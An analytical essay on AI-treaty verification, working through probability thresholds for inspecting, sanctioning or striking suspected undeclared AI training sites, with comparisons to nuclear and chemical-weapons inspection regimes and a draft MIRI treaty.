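Only the ratio of the two harms matters, so they can be in any unit. Suppose that inspecting an innocent site does 1 unit of harm, in lost working time and exposed secrets, and that ignoring a real violation does 50. Inspectors should then visit any site where the probability of a violation is above 1/51, or about 2%. For a military strike, suppose that hitting an innocent site does 9 units of harm and leaving a violation alone does 1. The strike is then justified only if the probability is above 90%. These harm values are invented, but they show how widely the thresholds can differ. In the earlier search of a million buildings, a joint flag from two independent tools (3.9% precision) would justify the inspection, but even a joint flag from three (78%) would not justify the strike.

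If inspectors visited only sites right at the 2% threshold, 49 visits in 50 would find nothing, and the rule would be working as intended. Strikes on sites right at the 90% threshold would hit an innocent site one time in ten.

The same step can need different evidence at different sites. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), a War on the Rocks article describing a warning agreement between the United States and China, points out that inspectors checking a training run could also learn how quickly a state can mobilise its computers and which buildings do national-security work. If inspecting a military site does 5 units of harm instead of 1, the threshold for inspecting it rises from 2% to about 9%.

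The formula also assumes that acting against a real violator prevents all the harm. If acting prevents only a share s of the harm, sM replaces M. Suppose inspectors arrive after the owner has trained and copied the model. Daley says that a system which detects a forbidden run this late "provides information, not a warning". If the visit prevents only a tenth of the harm, the threshold for the ordinary inspection rises from 2% to about 17%.

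### When the feared harm is enormous

Under this formula, the threshold falls towards zero as M grows, so anyone who expects a catastrophe could justify force on very weak evidence. Some supporters of an AI treaty do expect one. The *Summary* (2026) of the draft treaty, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), starts from the premise that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods.

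Suppose a strike on an innocent building would kill 100 people and do no other harm, and an undeclared site left alone has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leading to the death of all eight billion people. The expected toll of leaving a site alone is then eight million deaths, so the rule would allow a strike on any building with more than about a 1 in 80,000 chance of being an undeclared site. In the search of a million buildings, one in 2,200 of a single tool's flags was correct. That is above the threshold, so the rule would allow strikes on every flagged building, about 10,000 of them innocent.

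This calculation leaves out war. If a strike on a nuclear-armed state had a 1% chance of starting a war that killed a billion people, it would cause ten million expected deaths from war, whether or not the suspicion about the site was correct. That is more than the eight million expected deaths from leaving a violating site alone, so no amount of evidence would justify the strike. If the chance of war were 0.1%, the expected deaths from war would fall to one million, and the strike would be justified if the probability of a violation were above 12.5%. Nobody can measure the chance of war this precisely, or the chance that one site leads to extinction. Scher and colleagues call a single superintelligence built outside the treaty "comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange".

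The calculation also assumes that governments can only strike or do nothing. Suppose they can inspect first, that the inspection shows for certain whether the site is guilty, and that the week it takes adds only a hundredth of the total risk. If the site is guilty, the delay adds 80,000 expected deaths. If it is innocent, inspecting avoids a strike with an expected toll of a million. With a 0.1% chance of war, striking at once is better only if the site is more than about 93% likely to be guilty, compared with 12.5% when inspection isn't an option. A very large M therefore supports inspecting quickly much more strongly than it supports skipping the inspection.

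Delays matter more at larger sites. At full rated speed, 100,000 H100s would reach the banned 10^24 operations in less than three hours, 10,000 in a little over a day and 1,000 in about 12 days. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, an accused state has five days to explain itself and must then open the site within 24 hours of a decision to inspect. By then, 1,000 chips would be halfway through a banned run, and 10,000 could have finished five. A single such run would not be a catastrophe, since companies have already released models from larger runs. But Scher and colleagues point out that nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous, so we can't tell how long a delay would be safe.

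This uncertainty is part of the case for acting early. A government that waits for proof may wait until the dangerous model exists. Waiting also lets the danger grow. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year. If that continued, two years from now 1,000 H100s could do what takes 9,000 today. Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft, describes the agreement as a defensive military coalition, like those that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat. Allies who see an undeclared site as such a threat are unlikely to want 90% certainty before they respond.

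These are good reasons for a low threshold for questions and visits, but weaker reasons for a low threshold for force, because every party would have the same right to use it. A government that may strike at a 1% threshold must expect its rival to do so too, and its own secret but lawful computing halls would be among the targets. That would give innocent states a reason to hide their sites better or to strike first.

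In *Trust, but P(verify)*, an essay written with James McKeon on what AI specialists can learn from nuclear verification, Panda (2026) argues that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking. Governments find it hard to dismiss the worst case when a technology could do great damage, which is why fear of a Soviet first strike never left American planning. An inspection that clears a suspected site is therefore useful, even though it finds no violation.

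### How existing treaties decide on a visit

According to Panda, people who write about AI often conflate two kinds of nuclear verification. In one, the IAEA checks that a state's civilian nuclear programme stays civilian. In the other, arms-control verification, states check one another's compliance with agreed limits. A search for undeclared AI sites would need elements of both.

The IAEA sets its inspectors' detection goals in advance. They aim to detect the diversion of a "significant quantity" of material, which is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, roughly enough for one bomb. If the material is fresh, they aim to detect the diversion within a month. Traditional sampling plans are designed for a detection rate of between 20% and 90%, depending on the material, and a false-alarm rate of no more than 5%. An AI treaty could likewise state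 the smallest number of chips that inspectors must find, how quickly they must find them and what error rates the parties accept. The deadline would have to depend on how fast the chips can finish a forbidden run.

Those goals apply to material that a state has declared. For signs of undeclared activity, the Additional Protocol gives inspectors "complementary access", usually at 24 hours' notice. If the IAEA wants to visit a site to resolve a question or an inconsistency, it must normally let the state explain first. It can visit without waiting for an explanation if the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit, but it may not draw a conclusion until the state has had a chance to respond. An AI treaty also needs to set separate standards of evidence for inspecting a site and for accusing a state of a violation.

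The Chemical Weapons Convention favours the state that wants an inspection. Any party can demand a challenge inspection of any location in another party's territory. The Executive Council has 12 hours to stop it, and can do so only if three-quarters of its members (31 of 41) find the request frivolous, abusive or outside the convention's scope. Inspectors may still have to wait 108 hours after reaching the country to enter the site, and the host may protect secrets by covering equipment or logging off computers. An AI treaty couldn't let hosts log off computers, because inspectors could no longer see what the computers had been doing.

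No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. Accusing another government was still politically damaging despite the low legal threshold, and F includes that damage.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has never entered into force, puts the burden of justifying an on-site inspection on the state that requests it. At least 30 members of a 51-member council must vote for the inspection within 96 hours of the request. By contrast, a chemical-weapons inspection can proceed if 11 council members decline to object. The request must also rest on data from the test-ban treaty's sensors, technical information from a state's own national technical means, or both, so an informant's word is not enough. That rule may suit nuclear explosions, which shake the ground, but it would suit an AI treaty badly because a site with 100 H100s gives remote sensors little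 to record.

Both treaties allow penalties for abusive inspection requests. The chemical-weapons council can consider making the accuser pay for the inspection, and the test-ban council could also suspend the accuser's right to request another. An AI treaty would need to reserve such penalties for requests made in bad faith. If accusers had to pay whenever inspectors found nothing, they would wait until the probability of a violation was far above 2% before requesting an inspection.

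### Three inspections or seven

When negotiators set the number of inspections, they also decide how much doubt to accept. In 1963, for example, Washington and Moscow disagreed over whether to allow three or seven inspections a year. Daley notes that inspections offered both reassurance and a chance to spy, and each government weighed the two differently.

Suppose a country had 100 unexplained tremors a year and nobody could tell which were explosions. If one was a secret test, three random inspections would have a 3% chance of finding it, and seven would have a 7% chance. If ten were tests, the chance of finding at least one would be 27% with three inspections and 53% with seven. Whether 27% is enough depends on how much a rival could gain from ten secret tests and how much the inspectors could learn on their visits.

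The treaty the two governments eventually signed left out underground tests, which needed the most intrusive verification. An AI agreement could likewise cover only the large sites that satellites can find.

Scher and colleagues also set a quota of 20 challenge inspections a year in any one party's territory, which their council could change by consensus. In the search of a million buildings, two independent tools would jointly flag about 104, of which only four would be real sites. Each flagged building would therefore have about a 4% chance of being a real site, which is above the 2% threshold. But if inspectors visited 20 of them at random, they would have only about a 58% chance of reaching at least one real site. They would do much better to visit only the buildings that a third tool also flagged, since there would be about five, most of them real sites. When visits are scarce, a visit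 used on a weak lead is not available for a stronger one, so the threshold inspectors use in practice can be well above the one in the formula.

People can also use technical doubts for political ends. Daley gives the example of cavity decoupling, in which a state muffles an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. The method was real, but its effectiveness depended on the geology, the construction and the other traces it would leave. Opponents of a test ban stressed the assumptions most favourable to a cheater, while supporters stressed how hard the method would be to carry out and the consequences for a state that got caught. Daley expects the same argument over computing limits, where opponents could present every imaginable evasion as proof that nobody can verify the agreement.

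Daley also describes a feedback loop in which fear of spying leads a state to restrict inspectors' access, leaving more doubt about its compliance. Domestic critics in the other state then demand stronger proof, which inspectors can provide only with more access, and this increases the fear of spying. Better analysis software could speed up the loop because it can extract secrets from data that seemed harmless when the state handed it over. Daley's main remedy is to design monitoring so that the inspected state can check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He admits that nobody has shown this would work against a hostile state. If it did, inspecting an innocent site would do less harm, so a visit would require less evidence.

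### What the AI proposals allow

Scher and colleagues describe the enforcement steps in the most detail. A state with a concern notifies the suspected state, which must acknowledge the message within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for a comparable reply. If the clarification does not resolve the concern, the first state can turn to an Executive Council, whose first two members would be the United States and China. The council can order a challenge inspection on "credible information" about dangerous AI activities. If it finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend force.

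The inspection clause follows the Chemical Weapons Convention in outline but reverses its voting rule. Every council member must approve a challenge inspection, and the draft makes no exception for sites in a member's own territory, so China and the United States could each block inspections within their borders. The accused state must also approve the individual inspectors.

The draft lets any party take "Protective Actions" without a prior vote if there is "credible evidence" that someone is developing a superintelligence, or is about to, in breach of the rules. These actions range from cyber-sabotage and the seizure of chips to military strikes, and must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. The council reviews them afterwards, presumably by consensus, so the United States and China could each block a finding against itself.

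A strike against either of these states would therefore need less agreement than an inspection. The draft says that milder measures should come before force, such as trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. But its examples don't include an inspection, and it waives the whole sequence in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". Since the drafters think that AI can advance dangerously fast, a government could describe almost any suspected site as time-sensitive.

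Scher and colleagues defend this design by arguing that any agreement needs both the United States and China, and that neither would trust anyone else's verification, so the draft lets both run their own. They also say that no treaty can prevent a state from taking action it considers necessary for its security, and that stating the conditions openly may deter violations and limit abuse. Even so, the veto over inspections undermines the step most likely to prevent a mistaken strike. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, neither the accuser nor the accused votes on whether to stop an inspection, but applying that rule to a council of two would leave nobody to vote. A simpler change would be to let each of the two states use its quota of 20 visits without the other's consent.

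Under another clause, anyone who develops AI without permission and above the draft's limits is presumed to be aiming for superintelligence, so an accuser needs to show only that the run took place and broke the limits. This avoids a potentially endless argument about intent and makes force easier to authorise, but the presumption applies regardless of how dangerous the run is. A university group that exceeded the limit by mistake would legally count as trying to build superintelligence.

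Under Daley's warning agreement, a jointly governed technical secretariat could act on weaker evidence because a mistaken finding would do much less harm. The secretariat would compare reports of chip use with chip inventories and other monitoring, and would request access when the evidence suggested a breach. Both states would agree in advance what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be. Daley's examples are tougher inspections and the loss of reciprocal market access, not force. However, a state determined to cheat would also have less to fear from these consequences.

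### A ladder from flag to force

Each enforcement step can produce the evidence needed for the next. The table below uses invented values, in which the harm of leaving a violation alone is always 50 and the harm of acting against an innocent party rises with each step.

| Step | Harm if the party is innocent | Probability needed | Evidence that could be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent check | 0.01 | 0.02% | One flag from a tool with tested error rates |
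| Query to the state | 0.1 | 0.2% | A flag that analysts could not explain from declarations and other records |
| Inspection | 1 | 2% | Two sources whose errors have different causes, or a specific tip from an insider |
| Sanction | 200 | 80% | Chips or records that inspectors found on site |
| Force | 450 | 90% | Confirmed findings, a continuing danger and the failure of milder steps |

A single tool's flags in the million-building search have a precision of 0.045%. A flag like that would justify a check by an analyst but not a query to the state, because a state that received 10,000 queries would soon stop answering them carefully.

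Whoever makes the independent check should not depend on the accuser. The IAEA set up its own satellite-imagery unit in 2001 for this purpose. According to Pabian, the unit combines images with other sources and helps plan inspections. He considers satellite imagery valuable but not enough on its own. The draft AI treaty would rely mainly on information from its members' intelligence services, because Scher and colleagues think that giving an international body its own full intelligence capability would be unprecedented. A small imagery unit would be far less ambitious. Its analysts should record their judgement before they see the software's score, since people tend to follow a machine they believe is accurate.

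An inspectorate could send a state a query about missing chips on the basis of trade records alone, even if it had no idea where the chips were. The missing chips could include smuggled ones, and Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. If the inspectorate suspects a particular site, a query gives the owner time to move the evidence. The draft treaty would allow five days for a reply, and a few servers can be moved in a van. Inspectors should therefore be able to visit without sending a query first when the warning would defeat the purpose of the visit, as the IAEA can.

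Some visits would not require suspicion of a particular site. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter, because smelters use enough power to disguise a large data centre. If every smelter is visited, no operator is singled out, so each visit does little harm and could be justified even by a very low probability that the site hides a data centre.

The wording of each finding needs a fixed meaning. The draft requires "credible information" before an inspection and "credible evidence" before force, but defines neither, so one government could read the same phrase as a 20% probability and another as 80%. US intelligence agencies use a standard scale on which "likely" means 55% to 80% and "very likely" means 80% to 95%. That scale is too coarse here because "very likely" covers probabilities on both sides of the 90% threshold. An inspectorate should give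 a numerical range and state separately how good its sources are. If a government's analysts give a range of 70% to 95%, they have not shown that the probability exceeds 90%.

The inspectorate has to test itself to know whether such numbers are reliable. It could slip images and records of known data centres, hospitals and cold stores into its analysts' ordinary work without telling them which cases were tests. If the analysts referred 30 of 40 test data centres for inspection, their detection rate would be 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 59% to 87%. This would test the software and the reviewers together. Daley recommends that the parties agree on which evasion methods to test, disclose who pays for the tests and have independent teams repeat them. Publishing every detail would help violators, so he would let a trusted panel keep sensitive methods secret and release its conclusions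 with their margins of error. The inspectorate could publish its error rates in the same way, with separate figures for small sites and for sites whose owners are hiding them.

Both superpowers would have to trust such a panel, which may take years of joint work. The Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas that negotiators later built into the test-ban treaty's monitoring system. Daley thinks AI needs much shorter cycles, and that national or unofficial exercises could start before any treaty exists.

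Secret sources are harder to test. A government may refuse to show how it knows about a site because that could expose an informant. Scher and colleagues mention a common intelligence-sharing rule that forbids recipients from passing information on without the originator's consent, sometimes even to oversight bodies. Secret evidence can reasonably support a visit, since inspectors will then check the site themselves. It should not support a sanction or a strike on its own, because the accused state can't respond to it and other governments can't check whether two agencies are relying on the same informant.

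The draft promises to protect whistleblowers' identities, but it also requires the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. A Chinese engineer who reported a hidden site in China would have to hope that the promise overrode this requirement. The treaty should say explicitly that it does, or insiders in the two most important countries will have good reason to stay silent.

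A state's refusal to admit inspectors is weaker evidence of guilt than observers tend to assume. Suppose guilty states refuse 80% of the time and innocent ones refuse 20% of the time, because some innocent states have unrelated secrets. A refusal would then multiply the odds of guilt by four, raising a probability of 3.9% to only about 14%. North Korea bargained for months over access to the tunnels at Kumchang-ri, which turned out to be empty. Iraq's obstruction of UN inspectors eventually led to a bombing campaign in 1998, and American analysts later badly overestimated the weapons the country still had.

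A treaty can avoid this guesswork by making it a violation to refuse inspectors entry. Failing to submit to IAEA safeguards counts as noncompliance, as Panda notes, whether or not the state is hiding anything. Other governments can be almost certain that a state has refused entry, so they can meet the 80% threshold for a sanction without claiming that it has any undeclared chips. The sanction should be proportionate to the refusal and end when inspectors get in. The state should also be able to propose another way to settle the question, such as letting inspectors count the chips without examining what they are running.

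Using force after a refusal is much harder to justify. Raising the probability from the 2% that triggered the visit to 90% would require evidence that multiplies the odds by 441. The refusal multiplies them by four, so the other evidence would have to multiply them by about 110. That is more than a single tool from the million-building search could add, even if its errors were independent of all the earlier evidence.

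An accused state also needs somewhere to appeal. The draft lets it complain about the misuse of force, but the complaint goes to the same council that would have handled the original accusation. A separate panel could re-examine the raw measurements if the inspectorate had kept them. The timing of the appeal should depend on how easily the parties can undo the enforcement step. An inspection can go ahead while the appeal is pending, because delay could let the owner remove the chips. A sanction can usually wait for the panel's decision, with a freeze on the suspected chips in the meantime. Nobody can reverse a strike, so an independent review has to come before it.

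Anyone who uses force under the draft would have to publish a statement of the purpose, the targets and the conditions for stopping. The statement need not include the evidence or the government's level of certainty, and the clause provides no compensation if the target was innocent. The owner of the al-Shifa factory had to commission his own soil tests after the United States destroyed it. A better clause would require the attacker to give the evidence to an independent panel before the strike, publish as much of it as possible afterwards and pay compensation for a mistake.

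An inspectorate that visits sites with a 2% probability of a violation will clear most of them, so it should announce each visit as a check and avoid the word "violation" until its inspectors have reported. If it makes an accusation that proves wrong, it should publish the correction as prominently as the accusation and identify which part of the evidence was wrong.
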